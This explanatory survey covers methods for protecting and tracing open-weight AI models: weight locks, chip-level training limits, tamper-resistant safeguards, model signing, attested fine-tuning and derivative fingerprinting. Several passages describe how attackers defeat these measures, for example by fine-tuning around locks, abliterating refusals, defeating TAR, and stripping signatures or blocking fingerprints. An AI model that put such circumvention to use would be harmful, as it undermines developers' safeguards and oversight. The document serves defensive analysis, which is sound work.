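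The missing part reaches the customer inside an adapter. The developer adds it to an adapter for some approved task and splits the sum in two. One part goes into a file that looks like any other adapter, and the other becomes the key, which stays in an enclave. The customer's device adds everything together:

damaged weights + adapter file + key = original weights + approved adapter

The customer therefore gets the model adapted to that task and never the original. This adds less than 1% to the running time on a smartphone.

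Ahn and colleagues assume that the attacker can read everything on the device except the key. They exclude physical attacks on the enclave and claim practical resistance, but offer no mathematical proof. In one test, they used fine-tuning to try to repair the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose score for matching pictures to descriptions had fallen from 0.267 to 0.118. Training on 1,000 examples raised the score to 0.159, and training on 100,000 raised it to 0.231. They describe the last figure as far below the original, but the attack recovered about three-quarters of the drop in one pass through the data.

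### Locks that survive updates

A developer can break the lock on its own model by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning shifts weights throughout the network, and the new weights may work without the key. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning locked versions of ResNet-152, an image classifier, to sort pictures into 100 categories. Under three earlier locking schemes, the fine-tuned model got 76% to 87% of the pictures right without a key.

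AdaLoc sets the 5% of neurons with the largest weights to zero in the public file and uses their true values as the key. Later updates change only those values, so the developer can send authorised users a new key without changing the public file.

The attacker in this case has the whole locked file, knows the model's design and can retrain it on a limited amount of suitable data, but cannot break into the hardware that stores the key. With a fifth of the training data, the attacker raised accuracy on the 100 categories to only 6.1%. Updating only the key lowers performance somewhat. On one test of sentiment in tweets, a language classifier scored 66.2% this way, against 74.5% when Wang and colleagues retrained all its weights, though on most other tasks the gap was small or absent.

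| Lock | Test | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLA | Four language models of 4 to 8 billion weights, general knowledge | 55–65% correct | Unusable at every key size tested |
| LoREnc | GPT-2, rise in perplexity | 0 | 120 |
| LoREnc | Llama 3, rise in perplexity | 0 | 8,793 |
| AdaLoc | ResNet-152, 100 categories of picture | 88.9% correct | 1.0% correct |
| AdaLoc | BERT, four categories of news story | 87.2% correct | 25.3% correct |

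(Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

These results are good evidence that the locks work against a thief who has only the file and a modest budget. The evidence for AdaLoc is the hardest to extend to current models, because Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers, whose task is much simpler than generating text. An authorised customer is also harder to stop than a thief. AdaLoc's key consists of the missing weights, so a customer who extracts it has the complete model and can retrain it at will.

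### Making training expensive

A developer may want everyone to be able to run a model but few people to retrain it. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, describe a lock for this purpose, called DLR-Lock, which they developed at Apple. It has no key. They measure a lock by how much it multiplies the cost of adapting a model. Let C(f → p) be the lowest cost, in GPU-hours, of bringing the original model f to performance p on a new task. If g is the locked version, a lock of strength κ has to ensure that

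C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p)

while g performs almost as well as f. They assume that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works but cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch.

This assumption rules out simple tricks. In some networks, a developer could divide one layer's weights by 100 and multiply the next layer's by 100. This would make training unstable without changing the network's answers, but an attacker who knew the trick could rebalance the layers in moments.

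DLR-Lock relies on a difference between running a model and training it. A chip answering a prompt can discard each intermediate result once the next step has used it. Training has to keep these results or recalculate them, because it works backwards through the network to correct the weights. Sakamoto and colleagues therefore replace each feed-forward module with a long chain of thin layers that has about the same number of weights.

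In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, each module has about 9.4 million weights. A thin layer has 65,536 weights (2 × 1,024 × 32), plus about 1,000 for a scaling step, so a chain of 141 thin layers has about as many weights as one module. Running the chain takes about as much arithmetic as running the module, but ordinary training has to store results from every layer, which raises memory use in these modules by a factor of roughly 32 (1,024/32). The developer trains each chain to imitate the module it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions.

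Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned locked and unlocked models on Wikipedia text and compared the cost of reaching the same quality:

| Model | Extra computation, at least | Extra time, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.4 times | 109 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.3 times | 189 times |
| Their own model, 0.6 billion weights | 3.3 times | 62 times |
| Their own model, 1.7 billion weights | 4.2 times | 48 times |
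| Their own model, 8 billion weights | 3.1 times | 40 times |

The time figures include time spent running slow code that an attacker could partly speed up, so the effort an attacker would need lies somewhere between the two columns. The locked models also never matched the unlocked models' best results on this text.

The lock was weaker in some other tests. When Sakamoto and colleagues trained their own models on a collection of unsafe answers, the locked versions needed 1.9 to 3.2 times as much text to reach their best result as the unlocked versions needed to match it. The researchers did not check whether the retrained models gave more harmful answers. On a simple task, judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, the locked models needed about as many training steps as the unlocked ones, though each step took much longer.

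The lock also makes the model less accurate and slower for ordinary users. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 73.0% to 58.1%. Sakamoto and colleagues expect that a developer could narrow this gap with more imitation training and the model's original training data, which they did not have. The locked model took 22% longer to process 32,768-token prompts and more than twice as long to process 1,024-token prompts. Shorter chains reduce the delay but also make the model easier to train.

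### What a well-funded attacker would pay

The fine-tuning run in the earlier example took two hours on one chip, which would cost about $6 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. If the figures for the two Qwen models held for a larger model, the lock would raise that cost to between $40 and $1,200.

An attacker who wants to fine-tune the model repeatedly would do better to remove the lock once, by training ordinary modules to imitate the chains. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this would take at least 7.5 × 10^18 operations for Qwen3-0.6B. That is slightly more than the developer used to lock the model, and about 50 times as many as one of their fine-tuning runs used. On the chip in the example, it would take about five hours and cost $16.

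Larger models would cost more to unlock. For a model that uses 50 billion weights for every token, the cost would be about $1,300 with the same amount of text, or about $110,000 if the amount of text had to grow in proportion to the model. Both estimates are probably low, because they leave out the cost of running the locked model to produce examples, and the unlocked model was still improving when Sakamoto and colleagues stopped training it. The attacker would also lack the developer's training data, though this made only a modest difference in the researchers' tests.

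A company or a state could easily pay $110,000, while most hobbyists could not. But only one attacker has to pay, because anyone who unlocks the model can publish the result, and everyone else can then fine-tune it at the normal price.

Abliteration could need even fewer computing resources. It only runs the model forwards on sample prompts before editing the weights, so it avoids the backward calculations that DLR-Lock makes more demanding. Sakamoto and colleagues did not test abliteration, but nothing in the lock's design seems likely to prevent it. DLR-Lock is therefore better suited to deterring people from adding knowledge than from removing refusals.

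### Chips that block training

A lock in the chip could cover every model that runs on it. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), describes two designs intended for export controls. With offline licensing, a chip can do a limited amount of work before it needs a new signed licence. With a "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small, pre-approved group of other chips, so a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into a supercomputer.

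Cluster-size limits and licences that count operations are both better suited to controlling very large training runs than fine-tuning. A cluster limit does not stop a fine-tuning job that takes two hours on one chip. A licence that counts operations would not stop it either, because answering customers' prompts for a few days can use far more operations than that job.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design closer to what a ban on fine-tuning would need. Each accelerator would have a second processor that monitors its work and enforces rules, and a single enclosure would protect both from tampering. The rules could be changed after the chip is sold.

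One possible rule would block training on the weights of protected models, but the monitor would have to recognise those weights, and an attacker could disguise them by rescaling layers or changing their order. A rule that allowed only training jobs with an approved signature would be much harder to evade, but every university and start-up with such a chip would need permission to train anything.

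Neither proposal describes a finished product. Current data-centre GPUs contain some of the necessary parts, such as those for remote attestation, but these do not restrict what the owner runs.

The nearest mass-market precedent is a limit on cryptocurrency mining. In 2021, NVIDIA sold graphics cards that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Within weeks, the company accidentally published a driver that removed the limit on one model, and in 2022 the mining firm NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed. A restriction on AI training would face similar efforts to bypass it and would not affect chips that people already own.

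### Safeguards trained into the weights

Developers have also tried to make safeguards survive retraining without changing the model's structure. The best-known attempt is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. The researchers tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and reported that its safeguards withstood attacks of up to 5,000 training steps.

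Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) later found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that small changes to the attack could defeat TAR and a similar method. The original tests had shown resistance to particular attacks, but a real attacker can keep adjusting the settings until an attack works.

Sakamoto and colleagues think the difficulty is fundamental, because the developer uses gradient descent to search for weights that gradient descent cannot easily change, and the attacker has the same tool. They illustrated this with a small network that reads handwritten digits, which they trained with a penalty meant to make its weights hard to retrain. They tried 29 settings of the penalty, each at three learning rates. None produced such weights without damaging the network's answers, even though the rescaling trick proves that such weights exist. They also cite Rosati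 and colleagues (2026), who studied locks that distort the main patterns in a model's weights and acknowledged that an informed attacker can easily reverse the distortion.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has withstood fine-tuning better than safeguards added after the main training run. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer. Earlier safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

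By the formula given earlier, that attack takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) = 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or only about nine hours on one chip. Finding the text is again harder, since the attack needs the equivalent of more than 2,000 novels, but a state with its own specialists and archives could probably do it.

### Fine-tuning for legitimate purposes

DLR-Lock increases the computing resources needed for every kind of fine-tuning. Sakamoto and colleagues present this as a strength, since an attacker cannot avoid the increase by choosing different data, but they acknowledge that it also affects harmless users. A hospital adapting a model to its own records faces the same increase as someone training it on weapons research. The burden may fall mainly on legitimate users, because a determined attacker can unlock the model once, while a hospital that respects the licence needs the extra resources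 for every update.

Key-based locks avoid this by letting the developer decide who can adapt the model. With LoREnc, the developer prepares adapters for approved tasks, while AdaLoc lets anyone with the key update the model with little compute. These locks could suit a company with a few hundred known customers, but not a model that anyone can download, because a student or a small firm would have to apply for permission first. The lock also cannot check what an approved customer trains the model to do.

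Data filtering does not raise the cost of ordinary fine-tuning. It mainly affects people who work in the filtered subject. A laboratory studying vaccines against dangerous viruses, for example, would have to supply the missing knowledge itself or get an unfiltered model from the developer.

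## Proving where a model came from

Signing schemes attach a record to a model of who made it and how, which anyone can check. Unlike encryption and locks, they do not try to stop people from altering the model. Proponents argue that if every legitimate model carried such a record, hosting sites and customers could refuse any model without one. An altered model would still work, but its maker would struggle to get it to anyone who checks for a record. Developers can also sign weights that are already public.

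### Hashes, signatures and a public log

Signing starts with a hash of the model file, like the hash that a processor computes to measure the software in an enclave. SHA-256 is a common method for computing the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build an altered file with the same SHA-256 hash as the original. The developer combines the hash with a private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check the signature, but not to create new ones.

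A model usually consists of many files, including several for the weights and others for settings. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) standard covers them all with one signature. The signing program lists every file with its hash, signs the list and saves the result in a separate file (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). A customer's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. Software can split very large files and hash the pieces in parallel, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry coalition CoSAI.

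A thief who steals a private key can sign altered models in the developer's name, possibly for years. Sigstore, a free signing service that Google (2025) recommends as the default for models, avoids keeping keys for long. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the process:

1. The signer logs in through an existing account, such as one with Google or GitHub.
2. The signer's software creates a pair of keys that exist only in memory.
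3. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the account.
4. The software signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a public log, which adds the time.

Nobody can change or remove an old log entry without leaving evidence. The log software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains that depends on every entry. Anyone who saved yesterday's final hash can check that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

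The signature log exposes backdated signatures. Someone who obtained an old key could set a computer's clock back and sign an altered model, but the log would show that the signature arrived after the certificate had expired. The log also exposes swapped files. If an intruder takes over a developer's account and signs an altered model meant for one customer, the customer's software will reject the signature unless it appears in the log. Once it is in the log, the developer can see the unauthorised release.

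A transparency log works only if someone reads it. Sigstore warns that misbehaviour by its own services could go unnoticed if no outsider monitors them. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that alerts software developers when new signatures appear for their packages.

### A base model and an approved derivative

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model, and a medical software firm fine-tunes it to summarise patient records. The developer tests the result and approves it. The records might look like this, with each hash cut to its first few characters:

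| | Base model | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file list | 7f3a… | c41e… |
| Signer | The developer | The software firm |
| Signed statement | The developer released 7f3a… | The firm made c41e… from 7f3a…, using data set 90bd… and certain settings |
| Second signature | None | The developer approves c41e… |
| Time in the log | 3 March | 20 May |

Before loading the derivative, a hospital's software would recompute its hash and check both signatures. If an intruder had substituted an abliterated copy, the hash would no longer be c41e…, and the software would refuse to load it. If the intruder had signed the copy under another name, the signature would be valid, but the hospital's list of trusted signers would not include that name.

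CoSAI recommends that anyone who fine-tunes a model add a new signature, and it treats such linked signatures as a more advanced stage than signing single models. The OMS format has room for statements about a model's origin, but in mid-2025 Maruseac and colleagues described support for them as still to come.

The link to the original model is often lost before the model reaches its user, because many people run compressed copies and compression changes the hash. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough detail for an outsider to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

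The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai supplied two details missing from the fairly good records of four repositories: a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision chosen for each part. They could then rebuild seven of eight compressed files exactly on ordinary PC processors. They propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of everything used to do it. Without that list, a repackager could remove a model's refusals during compression, and the developer's signature on the original would not reveal the change.

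### Attested fine-tuning

The software firm's statement about its training data could also be false, but an enclave can help verify it. In the simplest arrangement, the enclave hashes the base model, data and settings, carries out the whole training run, and signs a statement linking these hashes to the hash of the trained model. Remote attestation lets a customer confirm that an approved program produced the statement. *Laminator* (2024) proposes statements of this kind and tests them on models trained on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews.

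Large models are difficult to train entirely inside a processor enclave. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, training the image model ViT-Large in an enclave took 31 times as long as normal. AFTUNE, the paper's system for auditing a fine-tuning provider, therefore uses the enclave only for spot checks.

AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block, along with periodic copies of the weights, and sends the customer hashes of these records. The customer later picks some blocks, and an enclave on the provider's side repeats those calculations and compares the results with the records. The provider cannot adjust the saved numbers after learning which blocks the customer picked, because they would no longer match the hashes. Each block's output is the next block's input,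 so the records form a chain from the published hash of the base model to the finished weights.

The enclave has to allow for small differences because chips round numbers slightly differently. In the paper's tests, planting a hidden behaviour in the weights required changes orders of magnitude larger than these rounding errors.

| Model | Method | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples |
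|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All weights | 18–36% | 131–201 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter | 16–17% | 115–118 GB |
| Qwen2.5-14B | All weights | 14–32% | 165–315 GB |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Adapter | 14–15% | 159–160 GB |

Larger blocks reduce both costs but take longer to check. The provider can delete the saved data after the audit.

If a provider tampers with k of N blocks and the customer checks m at random, the chance of detection is roughly:

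1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ

Ten random checks have about a 65% chance of finding an altered block if 100 of 1,000 blocks were altered, but only a 1% chance if one was. This is a weakness because a small amount of harmful data can undo safety training. The paper therefore proposes checking the first few layers at every training step, since the data enters there. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this means checking about an eighth of the blocks if each block covers four layers.

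A developer could use the same method to audit a firm it has authorised to fine-tune its model, though the paper does not test this. The audit would confirm which data the firm used, but someone would still have to judge whether the data was harmless.

### Proofs of training

Some researchers want evidence that does not depend on trusting a chip. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the trainer save copies of the weights at intervals and record the data and settings used. A verifier then repeats selected stretches of training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next.

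A dishonest trainer might invent a plausible training record. To make this harder, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, had the trainer commit in advance to the random numbers used in training. They also had the verifier test whether a document was in the data at a given point in training, using the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. But the verifier needs to see the weights and the data, and a developer may not want to share either.

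A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. However, producing the proof takes far longer than the calculation itself. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. They consider proving every step of a large language model's training impractical with current techniques.

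Fine-tuning with adapters takes less work to prove. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of the whole adapter training process on models with billions of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a method for proving that a model came from a particular public base model, training program and data set, and describes it as feasible today. These are the inventors' own assessments, and independent tests would help to check them.

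Liang and colleagues reached 13 billion weights by proving only how a finished model scores on test texts, not how it was trained. The trainer first commits to the weights, and an auditor then chooses the texts. The trainer proves the committed model's scores without revealing the weights. Producing the proof takes 131 seconds for a model of that size, and checking it takes under half a second, though these timings cover only the main operations. An auditor could use this method to test whether a private derivative still refuses harmful requests.

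### When the maker does not cooperate

All of these methods depend on the maker's cooperation. CoSAI treats a signature as a claim by a named party. The customer can choose to trust that party, and can stop if the claim proves false. A hobbyist who abliterates a model can delete the signature file and upload the rest. Many harmless models are also unsigned, so the missing signature does not set the altered model apart. An investigator would have to study the model itself to identify its source.

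The hobbyist could also sign the uncensored model truthfully, because Sigstore issues certificates to anyone with a suitable account. The model would then have a valid signature and an accurate record of its origin, which might help a court find the maker but would not make the model safer.

A missing signature matters only where hosts or customers refuse unsigned models, and they must also decide which signers to accept. A hospital can enforce such a rule on its own machines because its staff rarely need models from strangers. A site like Hugging Face would have to turn away a large share of its contributors or judge which of them to trust. Even then, people could share models elsewhere, and anyone who wanted an uncensored model could run it without checking the signature.

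### Who signs and who checks

Signing used to be rare on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed updates in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. The signatures were of an older kind, which covers changes to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so visitors generally had to rely on the site's own verification label.

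Some large companies have since adopted the newer standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, although NVIDIA elsewhere describes complete coverage as an eventual goal. One signed entry is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy, but does not prove that it matches Meta's release. IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, though it describes the feature as experimental in its instructions for checking the signatures.

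Publishers have been quicker to sign models than customers have been to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that checking at the point of use is still manual. Kliukovkin works on KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on servers, which usually downloads whatever files it finds at a given address. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check signatures before a model runs, but administrators have to mark which models it should check.

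The check can run with almost no delay, so speed is not a good reason to skip it. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards can add up to 53%. He has proposed that KServe verify signatures during the download, but the project had not adopted the design by July 2026.

Model hubs could also check signatures. OpenSSF describes a hub that verifies them automatically and displays a "signed" label, and CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject models with invalid or incomplete signatures. A hub that rejected only those models would still accept an abliterated model with no signature.

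## Detecting derivatives whose makers do not declare them

A company that builds its product on another developer's model may want to hide this. The licence may forbid commercial use or require a credit, or the company may have told investors that it trained the model itself. The company can delete the signature file and rename the model, but it has to keep most of what the original learned, because replacing that would cost about as much as training a new model. Supporters of tracing therefore argue that a derivative nearly always carries traces of the original. If investigators can find them, the original developer can sue the company or ask hosting sites to remove the derivative.

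Most of these tests also work on models that are already public. The strength of the evidence depends on whether investigators can download the suspect model's weights or can only prompt it.

### Comparing weights

The distance between two models' weights is difficult to interpret because it is hard to say how close two unrelated models should be. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using order instead of distance.

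The middle of a feed-forward module contains thousands of values called hidden units, some of which the LLA lock shuffles. Their order depends on the random numbers that training started from, and changing it does not affect the model's answers as long as the surrounding weights change to match. If two developers train models separately, the first unit in one model is no more likely to resemble the first unit in the other than to resemble any other unit there. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but does not change their order.

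The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then compares the resulting order with the original order:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, d is how far each one has moved, and r is 1 if none has moved. Suppose a module has five units and the matching gives the order 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. Two units have moved one place each, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the models are independent, all 120 possible orders are equally likely, and only five of them score 0.9 or more. The p-value, the probability of a match at least this good by chance, is therefore 5/120, or about 4%. With 11,000 units, even an r of 0.1 would occur by chance less than once in 10^25 tries. The test then combines the results from all the layers.

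Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified every one. For several descendants of Llama 2, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. One of them, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as much text as Llama 2 itself. Abliteration changes the weights far less than that, so the test should easily recognise an abliterated copy. The p-values for unrelated pairs were scattered between 0 and 1, as expected by chance, so an investigator can set the rate of false positives by choosing how small a p-value to act on.

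Someone who knows about the test can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version. In most current models, each hidden unit depends on two sets of weights, and a shuffle has to rearrange both in the same way. The second version matches the units once with each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. It gives no exact p-value, but it separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It also identified a Llama 2 derivative after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 feed-forward modules from scratch. Because it works on models of different sizes, it could show which Llama 3.1 layers Meta kept when cutting the model down to a smaller one.

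Neither version shows which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. Both treat a distilled model as independent if its training began from fresh random weights, even if it was trained entirely on the other model's answers.

Other methods give a similarity score without a p-value, and their reliability depends on the kind of retraining. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that four earlier scores failed to recognise a model's descendants after further training on code, though the paper's own test succeeded. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two scores based on weights fell clearly for some fine-tuned models, while a new score based on internal activity stayed close to its maximum of 1. Two other activity-based scores stayed fairly high when the researchers compressed the models.

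### Questioning a model from outside

A web service does not show its model's weights, so an investigator has to identify the model by sending it prompts and studying the answers.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses the fact that a fine-tuned model still tends to choose the same next token as its parent. The test sends thousands of short random prompts to the suspect model and its suspected parent, and counts how often the first token of their answers matches. It repeats the count with control models that are not the suspect's ancestors. The suspect is classed as a derivative only if its answers match the suspected parent's significantly more often than they match those of any control.

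For example, suppose the suspect agrees with its alleged parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the gap is nearly eight standard errors, and the choice of prompts cannot plausibly explain it. But two unrelated medical models might also agree this often if they learned from similar texts, and the test's p-value does not account for that possibility.

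Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of its positive verdicts were correct. Using more prompts helped it find derivatives but also led it to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. On the larger of two collections, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of positive verdicts that were correct from 95% to 92%. The controls mattered more than the number of prompts. With only four controls chosen at random from that varied collection, fewer than 10% of the positive verdicts were correct. The researchers assumed that the maker was not trying to evade the test.

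A test that compares models' answers might also detect a distilled model, because the student learns to answer like its teacher. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for a whole chain of ancestors, includes distilled models in its collection. But similar answers alone would not show whether the maker had held the original weights.

### Memory of the training order

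Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to rule out similar training data as the explanation when two models resemble each other. A language model remembers texts from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle the texts into a random order, so an independently trained model should show no trace of that order.

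The developer takes a sample of its training texts and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. The developer then calculates the correlation between these probabilities and the texts' positions in the training run. Comparing the results with those of an unrelated model reduces the noise, since some texts are easy for any model to predict.

The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it convincing. The test statistic is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of texts. With a correlation of 0.01 and a million texts, the statistic is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in 10^22 tries.

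Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training data. The sample included models made by ordinary fine-tuning, by training on human preferences and by averaging several fine-tuned models. The p-value was at most 10^-8 in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their makers would have escaped detection only by degrading the models.

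The main obstacle is that most developers keep their training data secret, so they can run the test themselves but outsiders cannot check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test works best when the service provides the probability of each token, although the researchers obtained low p-values by estimating the probabilities from answers alone.

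*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a cheaper but less accurate test, which identifies models from the pattern of their single-token answers. When the test is set so that both kinds of error are equally common, it rejects 7.3% of true matches and accepts 7.3% of false ones. Heavy retraining can also hide a model's family. One NVIDIA model, a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, looked more like Alibaba's Qwen models than like any Llama.

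### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also plant a mark before release by fine-tuning the model to give chosen answers to secret prompts. If a suspect service later gives the same answers, it is probably running that model or a derivative. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced this approach for models that generate text and reported that the marks survived extensive fine-tuning.

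If the prompt is a string of random words, the model's trained response tends to survive retraining, because ordinary text has little effect on it, but the operator of a service can easily spot and block the prompt. A natural sentence attracts less suspicion, but training the model to give a bizarre answer to it damages the model, and later fine-tuning tends to erase the answer.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes fingerprints that pair natural sentences with unusual but sensible answers. Suppose the prompt is the start of a sentence about bread, and the words "oven", "flour" and "yeast" together account for 80% of the probability for the next word. The developer picks one of the three next most likely words, perhaps "kitchen", and trains the model to give it. The researchers planted 24,576 such fingerprints in an 8-billion-weight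 Llama 3.1 model without significantly reducing its performance. Earlier methods either degraded the model after a few hundred fingerprints at most or relied on prompts that were easy to block.

Large numbers are useful because an unrelated model will sometimes give the agreed answer by chance. If the developer tests M prompts, requires at least m matches and chose each answer from k words, the false-positive rate is at most:

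exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, ten prompts and six required matches, this limit is 24%, which is too high to be useful as evidence. With 100 prompts and 60 required matches, it is below one in a million.

Several teams have since tested how well planted fingerprints survive fine-tuning or compression. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) fine-tuned marked models on French conversations. *KinGuard* (2026) and *DNF* (2026) fine-tuned theirs on common instruction and chat datasets, and *SIF* (2026) compressed a model that handles both images and text.

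| Source | Type of fingerprint | Change to the model | Fingerprints that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* | Instructional | Fine-tuning in French | 0–40% |
| *DNF* | Instructional | Two rounds of fine-tuning | 100% |
| *DNF* | HashChain, natural prompts | Two rounds of fine-tuning | 0% |
| Nasery and colleagues | Their own, 1,024 planted | Fine-tuning on instructions | 77% |
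| Nasery and colleagues | Their own, 1,024 planted | Equal merge with an unmarked Llama 3.1 | 61% |
| Nasery and colleagues | Their own, 1,024 planted | Merge with only 20% of the marked model | About 10% |
| *SIF* | Its own | Compression to 8 bits per weight | 89% |
| *SIF* | Its own | Compression to 4 bits per weight | 49% |

The results for instructional fingerprints conflict. *KinGuard* also found them unreliable after fine-tuning and reported that merging quickly erased them, while *DNF* found that they withstood merging fairly well. Differences in the models and retraining data probably explain part of the conflict. All these papers promote a new method and compare it with older ones, so independent tests would be more convincing. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), for instance, reports that most of its own fingerprints survive both fine-tuning and compression.

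A developer can identify a derivative even if some fingerprints are lost. After a model is merged in equal parts with another, 61% of Nasery and colleagues' fingerprints still work, so testing 400 prompts should produce about 244 matches. Requiring 200 matches would keep the false-positive rate below one in a billion. A determined opponent is a bigger problem. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes attacks that get past most existing schemes, for example by detecting the secret prompts or suppressing the agreed answers.

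Distillation would probably remove the marks too, because the ordinary questions and answers used to train the student model are unlikely to include the secret prompts. Once a prompt has been used as evidence, the developer has to assume that it is public and that the operator can block it.

Planted fingerprints, unlike the other tests, can show which customer leaked a model, provided the developer gives each customer's copy a different set. Customers could try to evade this by combining their copies and withholding any answer on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore put each fingerprint in a random selection of copies, so that any small group of copies still has some in common. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three customers working together, about 500 fingerprints per copy were enough to identify at least one of the three almost every time.

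### Searching two million models

These error rates have very different consequences when an investigator searches a whole hosting site instead of testing one suspect model. Suppose a site hosts 2 million models, of which 1,000 are unauthorised derivatives, and a test detects 95% of those derivatives.

| | False positives: 0.1% | False positives: one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised derivatives flagged | 950 | 950 |
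| Innocent models flagged | About 2,000 | About 2 |
| Chance that a flagged model is unauthorised | 32% | 99.8% |

A test that wrongly flags only one innocent model in a thousand would therefore flag twice as many innocent models as guilty ones. At a false-positive rate of 7.3%, like that of *One Token Is Enough*, a test would flag about 146,000 innocent models. Nikolić and colleagues reported 90–95% correct verdicts, but that accuracy would not hold here because derivatives made up most of their collections and are only one model in 2,000 in this case.

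Checking against several protected models increases the number of false matches. If the site compares every model with 500 protected ones, even a false-positive rate of one in a million per comparison produces about 1,000 false matches. The exact tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Kuditipudi and colleagues can achieve a much lower false-positive rate. A site could use a test that needs little compute to select likely matches, then an exact test to check them.

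Computing power is not a serious barrier to large-scale testing. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 5 million tokens to test each OLMo derivative. At that rate, testing 2 million models of 8 billion weights each against one protected model would take about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. This would cost roughly $330,000 on the chip in the earlier examples, excluding the cost of downloading and loading the models.

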